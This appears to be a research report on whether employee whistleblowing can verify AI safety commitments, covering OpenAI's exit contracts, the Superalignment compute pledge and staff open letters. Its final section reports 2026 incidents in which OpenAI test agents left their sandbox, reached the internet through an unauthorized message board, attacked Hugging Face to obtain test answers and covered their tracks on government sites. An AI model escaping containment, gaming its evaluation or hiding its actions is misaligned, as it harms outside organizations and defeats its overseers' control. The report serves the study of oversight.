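A bomb hidden illegally would be about as easy to find as one hidden for the game. If bombs in the game rarely stayed hidden for more than two years, other countries could be fairly confident that illegal ones would not stay hidden longer.

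An AI developer and an external evaluator could adapt this game to measure how often staff report. They might plant a release record with a required test missing, and time how long someone takes to tell the evaluator. Repeated trials would replace the 0.5% a month assumed in the model with a measured rate. That rate would still overstate reporting of real breaches if managers planning one chose more loyal staff than the drill's organizers did. But employees could take part without accusing anyone of wrongdoing, and they would practice using the channel.

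False reports were the other common worry. A cheating government could send hundreds to exhaust the inspectors. Rotblat would have ignored anonymous reports, checked whether named reporters were acting in good faith and perhaps punished deliberate hoaxes. Ignoring anonymous reports seems a mistake, because it would exclude frightened witnesses along with hoaxers. Portnoy pointed to the European Commission of Human Rights, which had rejected about 95% of its more than 4,600 applications without asking the accused government to comment. He suggested passing reports about one country to its adversary, which could check them against its own intelligence. Among AI developers, this would mean giving one company's internal complaints to a competitor, so an independent evaluator would be a better recipient.

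### Designs for AI agreements

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes whistleblower programs among its six layers of verification, and their design is meant to fix several of these problems. Employees could confidentially view some of the claims their employer has made to the verifiers. A cluster engineer who did not know whether a training run was forbidden could then compare what the company declared with what the machines were doing. Staff would also meet regularly with the verifiers in person, and these meetings are harder to suppress than letters or phone calls. If everyone attends, attendance does not reveal who has complained. The program could also accept anonymous reports and pay rewards.

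Verifiers would also interview employees, including those who do not want to report anything. People who have agreed on a lie may contradict each other under questioning. To protect trade secrets, the interviewers would keep to a narrow list of subjects agreed in advance, and a national verification office could hire citizens of third countries to ask the questions. More reliable lie detectors would make interviews more useful, but the paper does not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

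All this depends on the cooperation of the government or company under inspection. A government or company that planned to cheat could confine the work to a small group of vetted people and watch them closely. The published contributor lists for well-known models suggest that this would be a big change from normal practice.

| Model | Core contributors | All listed contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, without Microsoft staff) | 85 | 287 |
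| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

If 85 people recognized a breach, and each had the model's 0.5% monthly chance of making a credible report, the chance of exposure within six months would be 92%. At the rate estimated for Dimona's plutonium plant, that chance would be a little over 1%. A rival can therefore learn very little from the number of witnesses unless it also knows how freely they can speak. Developers may also need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering. The paper raises the possibility of training those systems to report violations. A developer could remove that behavior, but the people who did so would become witnesses.

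Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective and that both have strong precedent. That precedent is weaker for disclosures about secret weapons. Pasechnik and Alibek went to foreign governments, and Vanunu and Mirzayanov went to the press. None of them used a formal program of the kind that AI agreements would create, so their cases cannot show how well one would work.

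Companies should be easier to report on than states. An AI developer can dismiss an employee, sue them or take away their shares, but it cannot imprison them, and they can look for another job without leaving the country. A government can also protect an employee from their company, whereas no higher authority could have protected Vanunu from Israel. This advantage would shrink if governments took over frontier AI projects or classified the work. An employee who reported a breach might then face prosecution for disclosing state secrets, as Mirzayanov did.

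Unlike companies, states can pass laws that give their citizens a right and a duty to report violations, as Rotblat wanted. A promise between companies changes nobody's legal obligations, so an employee's confidentiality agreement remains in force even if the employer is breaking that promise, much as German treason law still applied to journalists who exposed violations of the Treaty of Versailles. Developers could remove part of this obstacle by adding a clause to every employment contract that permits staff to tell a named external evaluator about breaches of shared commitments.

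## What a single employee of an AI developer can see

Permission to talk to an external evaluator helps only employees who can tell that something is wrong. They need to know both what the company promised and what it did, and at a large developer these are often known in different departments. Obsolete's April 2025 article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quotes a former OpenAI employee who found safety procedures there "very siloed". The employee "could never really tell what we had promised", whether the company had done it, or who was working on it.

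This evidence comes from one anonymous person, whose job may have had little to do with safety. But OpenAI had published some of its promises, so part of the problem would be easy to fix. The company could list each promise on an internal page and name the person responsible for it.

### Who would notice a broken promise

Developers do not seem to publish lists of which staff can see what, so the table below relies on inferences from the work each role involves. It compares three promises a developer might make.

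| Promise | Likely to see a breach | Unlikely to see it |
|---|---|---|
| Pause large training runs | Researchers on the run, cluster engineers, finance staff who approve the cost | Policy and legal staff, product engineers, safety researchers without access to the project |
| Test each model for dangerous capabilities before release | Evaluation staff, the manager who approves the release, whoever writes the safety report | Cluster engineers, researchers who train the model, most product staff |
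| Give safety work a fixed share of computing power | Staff who allocate computing power, finance chiefs, heads of research | Most safety researchers, and nearly everyone else |

More employees could witness a forbidden training run than any other kind of violation, but few of them know the exact wording of the commitment it breaks. The policy and legal staff who know the wording have no reason to look at the computing cluster's job queue.

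An employee outside the evaluation team may be able to check whether a safety test took place. OpenAI's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets employees request a summary of the test results and of an internal safety committee's recommendation. If nobody ran the test, there would be no results to summarize. However, the framework makes an exception for highly sensitive information, so a refusal is only weak evidence that the test was skipped. Making a request also draws attention to the employee.

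The computing-power promise is the hardest to check because it concerns a share. Suppose a developer promises safety researchers 20% of its computing power and gives them 2,000 of its 10,000 chips. A year later it has 30,000 chips and the researchers get 3,000. Their allocation has grown by half, but their share has fallen to 10%, and most of them would see only the growth. A very large shortfall is easier to notice. OpenAI's Superalignment team never got the computing power the company had promised it, according to a Fortune report that Obsolete cites.

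Even someone who knows the totals has to decide what counts as safety work. Research that makes a chatbot follow instructions more reliably could count as safety or as product development, and a company short of its target has an incentive to call it safety. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes the distribution of computing power as relatively straightforward for companies to track. If a developer showed these figures to all its safety researchers, together with its definition of safety work, many more people could notice a breach.

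### Compartmentalization in practice

Most public accounts of compartmentalization concern OpenAI, although other developers may be just as restrictive. While OpenAI was developing its o1 reasoning model in 2024, only employees with clearance for the project could discuss it in shared office space, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, which relays reporting by the Financial Times. Some staff found this policy, known as "information tenting", almost impossible to work with. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the newspaper. OpenAI later refined the policy but kept the principle.

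By mid-2025 OpenAI employees needed clearance for each project they worked on. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that the company also kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection. The aim was to prevent leaks of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) reports that OpenAI also vetted staff more closely.

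Developers have good reasons to limit what each employee can see. A thief who copies a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards and has made no safety promises, so protecting the weights also protects the shared commitments. Foreign intelligence services may try to recruit staff. The detailed results of a biological-weapons test could help someone build a weapon, which justifies withholding even some safety records from most employees.

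OpenAI reportedly sped up its measures after DeepSeek released a model in January 2025 that was allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output, a technique called distillation. This is a weaker justification for limiting what employees say to each other in the office, because such limits do little to prevent distillation when anyone who can use a chatbot can collect its answers.

An employee without clearance for a project cannot tell whether the company tested its model as promised, which weakens oversight. Much of this problem seems avoidable, because the company can keep compliance records separate from technical ones. The compliance records could show the employee that a test was due on 1 March and that the evaluation team finished it on 27 February, without revealing anything about how the model works.

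Reporting lines also limit what staff can see. In 2025 OpenAI consolidated safety governance under a Safety Advisory Group of its own staff, but Obsolete noted that the company's published framework did not name the members. An employee with a concern might not have known which colleagues would decide on it.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) describes how responsibility for biological and cyber risks went to senior staff in existing teams, and concludes that "no single team now holds the whole picture". OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team and says the research leaders for these risks all report to its head of safety.

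TNW also gives the case for the new arrangement, which is that a central safety team can become a place where warnings get filed and forgotten, whereas specialists inside the product teams are closer to the models. They may also be more likely to notice a rushed release. But a biology specialist can say only whether the biological tests took place. If the company promised to test for several kinds of danger and left one out, the head of safety and a few others may be the only people who could notice.

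### What staff know about reporting

Recognizing a breach does little good if an employee does not know where to report it or does not trust the people who would receive the report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies, interviewed current and former staff of frontier developers. According to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, many employees do not know, understand or trust their company's internal reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedure. Another expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

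AIWI does not say how many people it interviewed or how it chose them. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower organization are probably more worried than their colleagues, so the interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

A survey by AIWI and Coventry University may eventually provide numbers on barriers to speaking up and on channels for disclosure. It is open to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. To protect respondents, AIWI does not record their IP addresses or require them to name their employer. It therefore has to verify them indirectly, partly with questions that only someone working at such a company could answer.

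Respondents decide for themselves whether to take part, so this sample will not be representative either. But this bias may make a finding of low awareness more convincing. Someone with a safety concern has more reason than most to look up the reporting policy, so if even these respondents did not know it, their colleagues would be unlikely to know it better.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. As reasons, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing shares.

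The 82% doesn't measure how many witnesses would hide a broken safety commitment. The question covers doubts about a product's accuracy as well as danger, and an employee who kept quiet in a meeting may have told a manager afterward. "AI workers" is also a much broader group than the staff of frontier developers, but those staff probably fear losing their shares at least as much, since the shares can be worth a great deal.

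For comparison, the hotline company Safecall surveyed more than 2,000 British employees in all kinds of work. According to Personnel Today's *Majority of UK employees would report workplace malpractice*, 67% believed they knew how to report wrongdoing, 53% thought they would remain anonymous and 38% expected consequences at work. Safecall sells reporting services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

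If AI staff were no better informed than these workers, only about thirteen of twenty witnesses to a breach would know how to report it. If the others never reported it, the chance of exposure within six months in the disclosure model would fall from 45% to 33%. That is just below the level needed to deter the company in the example, so a clear and well-known reporting procedure could be enough to deter it.

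Employees who know the procedure may still have reasons to stay silent. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses why staff might hold back even from a reviewer their company had invited. They may worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement. They may also realize that evidence of a known and neglected danger could make the company liable for negligence, or that a delayed release would cost everyone money. Private interviews would help with the fear of exposure, but what an employee disclosed could still cost colleagues money.

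### AI agents and human witnesses

AI agents now do much of the work that employees would once have done and seen. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites company figures showing that AI writes at least 75% of new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a general request while a person supervised and approved the result. The person can do this without understanding the result in detail.

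Anthropic's study *How employment is changing at Anthropic* by Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that agents working interactively with employees put in six hours for every hour employees worked. The ratio in the research organization was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

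Despite these figures, Anthropic tripled in size in a year and its number of technical jobs is still growing, as the Chinese summary 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* points out. But fewer people may now know any given piece of work well enough to recognize a breach. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he "barely" looks at raw code anymore. If an agent's change switches off a required safety test and a reviewer approves it without reading it, the reviewer is not a witness in the model's sense.

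Bodkin and colleagues looked for signs of declining attention in public software projects from 224 organizations. By June 2026, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early 2024 rate where there was evidence of AI use, and to 46% where there was none. Fewer comments could partly reflect better code, and practices inside frontier developers may differ. Still, the drop suggests that a formal human review is now weaker evidence that somebody understood the change.

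The mix of employees is also changing. The junior share of Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27% in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. At Theranos, two of the three employees who became sources for the *Wall Street Journal* were junior, although the third had directed the laboratory. This is only one case, but senior employees usually have more shares to lose, and managers may have chosen them partly for loyalty.

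Automation could also help witnesses. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave extensive logs, which make their work easier to audit than equivalent human work. A log showing that a manager told an agent to skip a test would be stronger evidence than an employee's memory of a conversation. But someone needs access to the log and a reason to open it, and in a restricted project, the only people with both might be the few who gave the instruction.

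Automation probably affects the three promises differently. A large training run still needs human researchers. According to Globaia's summary, the evaluator METR examined Anthropic's work between August and October 2026 and found that AI mainly helped researchers and could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Developers also track large uses of computing power, so finance and cluster staff have a record of them. A safety test needs far less computing power, and if agents run the tests and draft the report, there may be no human evaluators who remember asking for another week.

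Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If they could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work. The audits are mainly meant to prevent a general loss of understanding, but they would also keep more employees able to recognize a breach. If staff did not understand a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. Finding one specific hidden project is much harder. No frontier developer has tried the proposal.

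### From twenty witnesses to five

A company can lose most of its potential witnesses without dismissing anyone. Suppose it secretly starts a large training run despite promising to pause such runs, and twenty people would normally recognize the breach: eight researchers, six cluster engineers, three finance staff, two managers and one safety specialist.

The managers tell the engineers that the job is permitted work on an old model. They hide its cost in a larger budget item so the finance staff don't see it. They also deny the safety specialist access and replace five of the project's researchers with AI agents. Only the two managers and three researchers still recognize the breach.

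If each witness's monthly chance of making a credible report stays at 0.5%, the chance of exposure within six months falls from 45% to 14%, using the formula 1 − exp(−hnT). The time needed for an even chance of exposure rises from about seven months to about 28. A developer that needed nine months to train and release its model would then probably finish before anyone exposed it.

To make up for the missing fifteen, each remaining witness would have to be four times as likely to report. People in small groups may feel more responsible, and in the laboratory game described earlier, insiders were about three times as likely to speak up when nobody else could. But each of these five can still wait for one of the other four to report, and two of the five ordered the breach. Management would also have few suspects if one of them talked.

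If the nine engineers and finance staff had an accurate list of paused projects and could compare it with the job queue and the bills, the number of witnesses would return to fourteen. The chance of exposure would rise to 34%, just enough to deter the company in the example. They would not need access to the model's weights or the research behind it.

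## Open letters and public resignations at AI developers, 2024 to 2026

Staff at frontier developers have spoken out publicly many times since 2024. Most warned that the technology was dangerous or objected to a company policy, so a rival could learn little from them about whether their employer was keeping its promises. Of thirteen well-known disclosures between May 2024 and September 2026, only two included good evidence of specific misconduct, both about OpenAI and both from May 2024.

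### OpenAI's exit contracts

Until May 2024, OpenAI had departing employees sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. According to a Vox report by the journalist Kelsey Piper on 17 May 2024, quoted by the blogger Willison, the promise lasted for life, and even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign, or who signed and then spoke out, could lose all their vested equity (the shares they had already earned), which was likely worth millions of dollars.

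In 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, told Sam Altman that the company should "pivot to safety". By Kokotajlo's account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed. When Kokotajlo left in April 2024, the exit paperwork gave him 60 days to sign or lose his shares, and he refused to sign. In a statement that appears in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* (2024), he wrote that he and his wife had decided his freedom to speak was worth more than the shares.

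After the Vox report, Altman wrote on X that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He added that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then obtained a termination letter, signed by Kwon, that required departing employees, in plain language, to sign within 60 days if they wanted to keep their shares, according to excerpts on the blogger Hasnain's site. Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation papers of the company that handles OpenAI's equity, which gave that company sweeping powers over former employees' shares, according to Business Insider. Executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so these signatures don't prove that either man knew about the provision.

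On 23 May, six days after the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not canceled any vested shares and would not do so. NBC Los Angeles reports that the company said it was "incredibly sorry" to be changing the language only then. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that OpenAI released a majority of past employees from their non-disparagement agreements. The statement that Quartz quotes made an exception for mutual agreements, in which the company also promises not to criticize the employee. Senior staff who negotiate their departure are probably the most likely to have one, so the exception may cover some of the people who know most.

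OpenAI responded quickly, in six days, perhaps because anyone could read the documents and the company could solve the problem by changing a form. But the provision had been in place for about five years, and many departing employees must have seen it. Anyone who exposed it risked losing their shares. The contract therefore silenced former employees, who would otherwise have been freer to talk than current staff because the company could no longer fire them.

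In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's employment, confidentiality and exit agreements illegally kept staff from telling regulators about safety risks. Senator Chuck Grassley then wrote to the company, asking for copies of the revised agreements and the number of times employees had requested permission to disclose information to federal authorities (Grassley 2024). OpenAI said publicly that it had removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process, Whistleblowers Blog reports, which addressed only part of the complaint. The SEC does not seem to have published any finding.

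Raising a concern inside OpenAI may also have been risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its Superalignment team, wrote a memo warning that the company's defenses against espionage were poor. He sent the memo to the board after a major security incident, and he says human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI later fired him for leaking information. By his account, the leak was a planning document from which he had removed the confidential parts, and the company told him the memo was why he was fired rather than just warned. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that his security concerns did not lead to his departure. No outsider has seen enough evidence to settle the dispute. He too refused to sign the exit papers, giving up shares worth nearly a million dollars.

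### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The only current employee to give his name was Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers but wanted whistleblowers to be protected anyway.

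The signatories argued that employees are among the few people who can hold AI companies to account while government oversight is weak. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower law is not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. For example, if no law requires a safety test, an employee who reports that the company skipped it is not reporting anything illegal. Laws passed since then have partly closed this gap.

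The signatories asked companies to accept four principles:

1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested shares.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. It will let staff raise such concerns with the public as well, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

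OpenAI said that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. Google declined to comment. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI researcher, gave the most substantial reply. He thought the fourth principle would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right. He wrote that such disclosures could themselves be dangerous and that a narrower request to discuss risks without confidential material would have been enough. He also thought the letter threatened a useful understanding in the industry, under which staff had always been free to talk publicly about AI causing a catastrophe, often with their leaders' support, as long as they shared no confidential information.

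Achiam's worry about dangerous disclosures is reasonable, since details of a biological-weapons test should not end up in a newspaper. However, the evidence that a company broke a commitment is nearly always confidential too. Under the understanding he describes, an employee may say that AI could kill everyone but may not show anyone a release checklist with a line left empty. The letter's second principle would help because the employee could give the checklist to a regulator without anyone having to publish it.

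Two months later, OpenAI met part of the first principle by telling five senators that it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements, again except for mutual ones. No developer seems to have accepted the fourth principle as written. Mowshowitz, who supported the letter, also thought it was a lot to ask.

### The computing power promised to the Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than humans in *Introducing Superalignment*. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over four years. According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI relied on this promise to recruit researchers.

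*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that six people familiar with the work of the team co-led by Ilya Sutskever told Fortune the team never received anything close to that amount. OpenAI set its computing budget every quarter, gave the team far less, and routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Five of the sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted as a board member to fire Altman, who soon returned. Another said the problem had existed from the beginning.

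Sutskever's departure from OpenAI became public in mid-May 2024. Jan Leike, the team's other leader, spent his last day there on 16 May, according to a post reproduced in Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. The next day he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Kahn's article appeared on 21 May. The detection lag was therefore at most ten and a half months.

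OpenAI's 20% computing pledge is the clearest case in these years of staff confirming that a developer fell short of a measurable promise, although it was harder to measure than it sounds. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20%. If OpenAI had 10,000 chips in July 2023, a promise of 20% every year would have given the team 2,000 in the first year, while 5% a year for four years would have given it 500. If OpenAI could leave most of the commitment to the fourth year, 100 might have been enough in the first. The pledge also dedicated the computing power to the problem of superintelligence alignment rather than to the team, and said that many teams would contribute, so work elsewhere in the company could count.

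On the loosest reading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to meet its commitment. That defense is not very convincing, since the company turned down requests for chips from the team it had called its chief bet on the problem, then disbanded the team. But the vague wording made it hard for staff to show a breach before the deadline. A published schedule of chip-hours for each quarter would have let any team member check whether the company was on track.

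OpenAI did not respond to Fortune. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thanked Leike on X and wrote that the company needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They described an approach that relied more on testing models in development than on theoretical work about future ones. OpenAI may have had good reasons to change its research strategy, but it could have announced the change and openly withdrawn the promise.

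In their letter, published by Senator Schatz's office, the senators asked whether OpenAI would honor the promise and, if not, what share safety research was getting. OpenAI replied on 31 July that it would continue to uphold the promise. According to BNN Bloomberg's summary of the reply (2024), the 20% was now for "safety-related research over multiple years", whereas the original promise was for superintelligence alignment over four years. The new description is easier to satisfy because much more work counts as safety-related and there is no clear deadline. It looks like a quiet change to the commitment, although OpenAI may have meant only to paraphrase it.

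The case also offers a rough check on the disclosure model. About 25 people remained on the team when it ended. If that many recognized the shortfall for ten months before the story came out, there was one exposure in 250 person-months, or 0.4% per person per month, close to the model's assumed 0.5%. This can't confirm the assumption, because it is a single case and we know about it only because it came out. The timing also doesn't suggest a constant monthly chance, because the full story appeared within days of the team's end, when extra chips could no longer help the team.

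Others soon followed Leike, and that August Fortune (2024) named eight of them, including the OpenAI cofounder John Schulman. Rotblat would have counted a cluster of specialists changing jobs as a clue in itself. A rival could infer from it that something may be wrong with a company's safety work, but not which promise the company has broken.

### Departures and letters in 2026

Two researchers resigned publicly in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, published a letter warning that the world was in peril from AI and several other crises. He wrote that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he did not identify a broken commitment. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and wrote in the *New York Times* that she objected to advertising in ChatGPT because people tell the chatbot intimate things that advertisers could exploit. OpenAI had announced the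 advertising, so her disagreement was about policy.

Early in the year, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees also signed a letter titled "We Will Not Be Divided", urging both companies to keep refusing the Pentagon's demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. This was also a policy dispute, in which staff asked their employers to maintain a position and did not accuse them of abandoning one.

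The largest letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), appeared on 28 July. Its signatories wrote that competition keeps any single company or country from slowing down, and that the world lacks the tools to slow the whole field together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that it played down the danger, in comments that Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) reproduces.

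By 2 August the letter had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026). An early count quoted by Mowshowitz, based on LinkedIn headcounts, estimated that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed. These figures are weak evidence of how many would report a breach, because signing a letter that one's own chief executive has signed is fairly safe. Even so, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories withheld their names, according to a copy of the list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on 28 July. Some may have feared online abuse more than their employer. But if only just over three-quarters of these people would put their names to a request their leaders supported, fewer would probably put their names to an accusation.

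Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September reached the largest audience. His posts drew 169 million views, 28 times as many as Leike's, according to paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". He objected that the safety work at both companies was inadequate under such pressure, and that private companies should not be making this decision alone. He did not claim that the work was fake, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

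Two current employees backed him publicly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team, wrote that more senior employees are more concerned. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes both. Hubinger's statement is more informative than Coxon's because it describes the state of work he is responsible for. It still reveals no breach, since Anthropic had not promised to have such a plan by now.

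Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes that Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". According to Nolan, executives at both companies argue for continuing on the grounds that more capable models mostly follow their users' intentions better, and they hope such models will help make later ones safe. Skeptics have long suspected that talk of extinction is a way to make the products seem powerful, but Coxon denied that his posts were a marketing stunt.

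On the day Coxon posted, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one. A rival trying to find out whether OpenAI was slowing down would have learned more from that briefing than from the resignation.

### What the disclosures contained

The table sorts the thirteen disclosures by content. It leaves out "The OpenAI Files" of June 2025, in which two watchdog groups collected earlier accounts and documents (Fortune, 2025). The table ends before OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026.

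| Date | Disclosure | Content | Source named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI's exit contracts | Specific, with proof | Mostly not |
| May 2024 | Superalignment's computing power | Specific, with proof | No |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner on his dismissal | Specific, unproven | Yes |
| July 2024 | Complaint to the SEC | Specific, unproven | No |
| July 2024 | Rushed tests of GPT-4o | Specific, unproven | No |
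| May 2024 | Leike's resignation | General warning | Yes |
| June 2024 | Kokotajlo's statement | General warning | Yes |
| February 2026 | Sharma's resignation | General warning | Yes |
| September 2026 | Coxon's resignation | General warning | Yes |
| June 2024 | *A Right to Warn* | Policy | 7 of 13 |
| February 2026 | Hitzig's resignation | Policy | Yes |
| Early 2026 | "We Will Not Be Divided" | Policy | Partly |
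| July 2026 | *Pacing the Frontier* | Policy | About three quarters |

Some of these classifications are debatable. The proof about computing power consists of a published promise and six agreeing witnesses, without internal documents. The exit contracts are well documented but broke no safety promise. That leaves one proven case about a safety promise, which OpenAI had made alone. None of the thirteen disclosures proved that a developer had broken a shared commitment. Such breaches may be rare, or those who know of them may stay silent.

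Most of the evidence came from anonymous sources, although the people who issued warnings gave their names. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares. Aschenbrenner, an exception, gave evidence under his own name after he had already lost both. This pattern fits the understanding Achiam described, that staff may share their fears but not their evidence.

Companies' responses did not depend much on the strength of the evidence. OpenAI dropped the exit terms within a week, but the Superalignment team no longer existed by the time the public learned of its shortfall, and OpenAI faced no penalty. Coxon offered no evidence of a breach, yet Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days later. Coxon may not have prompted it, since AI models had hacked outside companies that summer and over a thousand employees had just signed the pacing letter. Still, public warnings may help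 bring about new commitments even when they reveal nothing about whether companies are keeping their existing ones.

The report about GPT-4o came closest to exposing a breach of a shared commitment. In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that they would test their models before release. A year later, employees told the *Washington Post* that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to meet a May launch date. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, though it acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. Both accounts could be true, because the pledge required testing but didn't specify how long it should take. If the companies had agreed on a minimum period, the dates in the test records would have shown whether OpenAI had broken the pledge.

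## The 2026 AI agent incidents and the dismissals at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed test environment and into other organizations' computers. (Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.) Published accounts from OpenAI, outside investigators, several newspapers and one of the victims show in unusual detail who noticed a problem and what came of it. The break-ins were accidents rather than defection from safety commitments. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff had not directed them and did not know about the worst one for several days. But executives had received warnings beforehand, and in the autumn OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, two of whom had helped to investigate.

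### How the incidents became public

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* ranks the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as the most severe incident. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble about six weeks before the attack. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using an unauthorized message board and reaching the internet, which the evaluation did not allow. OpenAI let the evaluation continue, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June an automated alert led a second team to more evidence.

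On 4 July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI revoked the compromised credentials and deleted the agents' messages, but on 11 July about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to their test.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it five days later. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to AI agents but said the company did not know whose they were. OpenAI learned almost by chance that the agents were its own. After an internal investigation, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them because the attacker had used them (Willison, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, 2026). OpenAI had publicly accepted responsibility by 22 July.

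OpenAI then invited two investigators from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organization, who published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for the invitation but describe tight limits on the investigation. The three investigators had six days to work through well over a thousand long transcripts, and had to rely on an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. They had no access to the unreleased model that ran 95% of the agents. They could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sighting in late May. The public knows about that sighting because OpenAI included the May activity in its own technical report.

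More incidents came out in September. The September dates below are those of news reports.

| What became public | Who made it public | Date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI's responsibility for it | OpenAI | By 22 July | Up to 11 days |
| Warning signs in late May | OpenAI | 26 August | About 3 months |
| Agents hijacking a German-language wiki | Outside investigators | 4 September | Weeks |
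| Agents reaching an Australian Medicare site | OpenAI | 23 September | Unclear |
| Agents reaching US government websites | OpenAI | 25 September | Unclear |
| Agents covering their tracks on government sites | Asymmetric Security, a cybersecurity firm | 1 October | Unclear |

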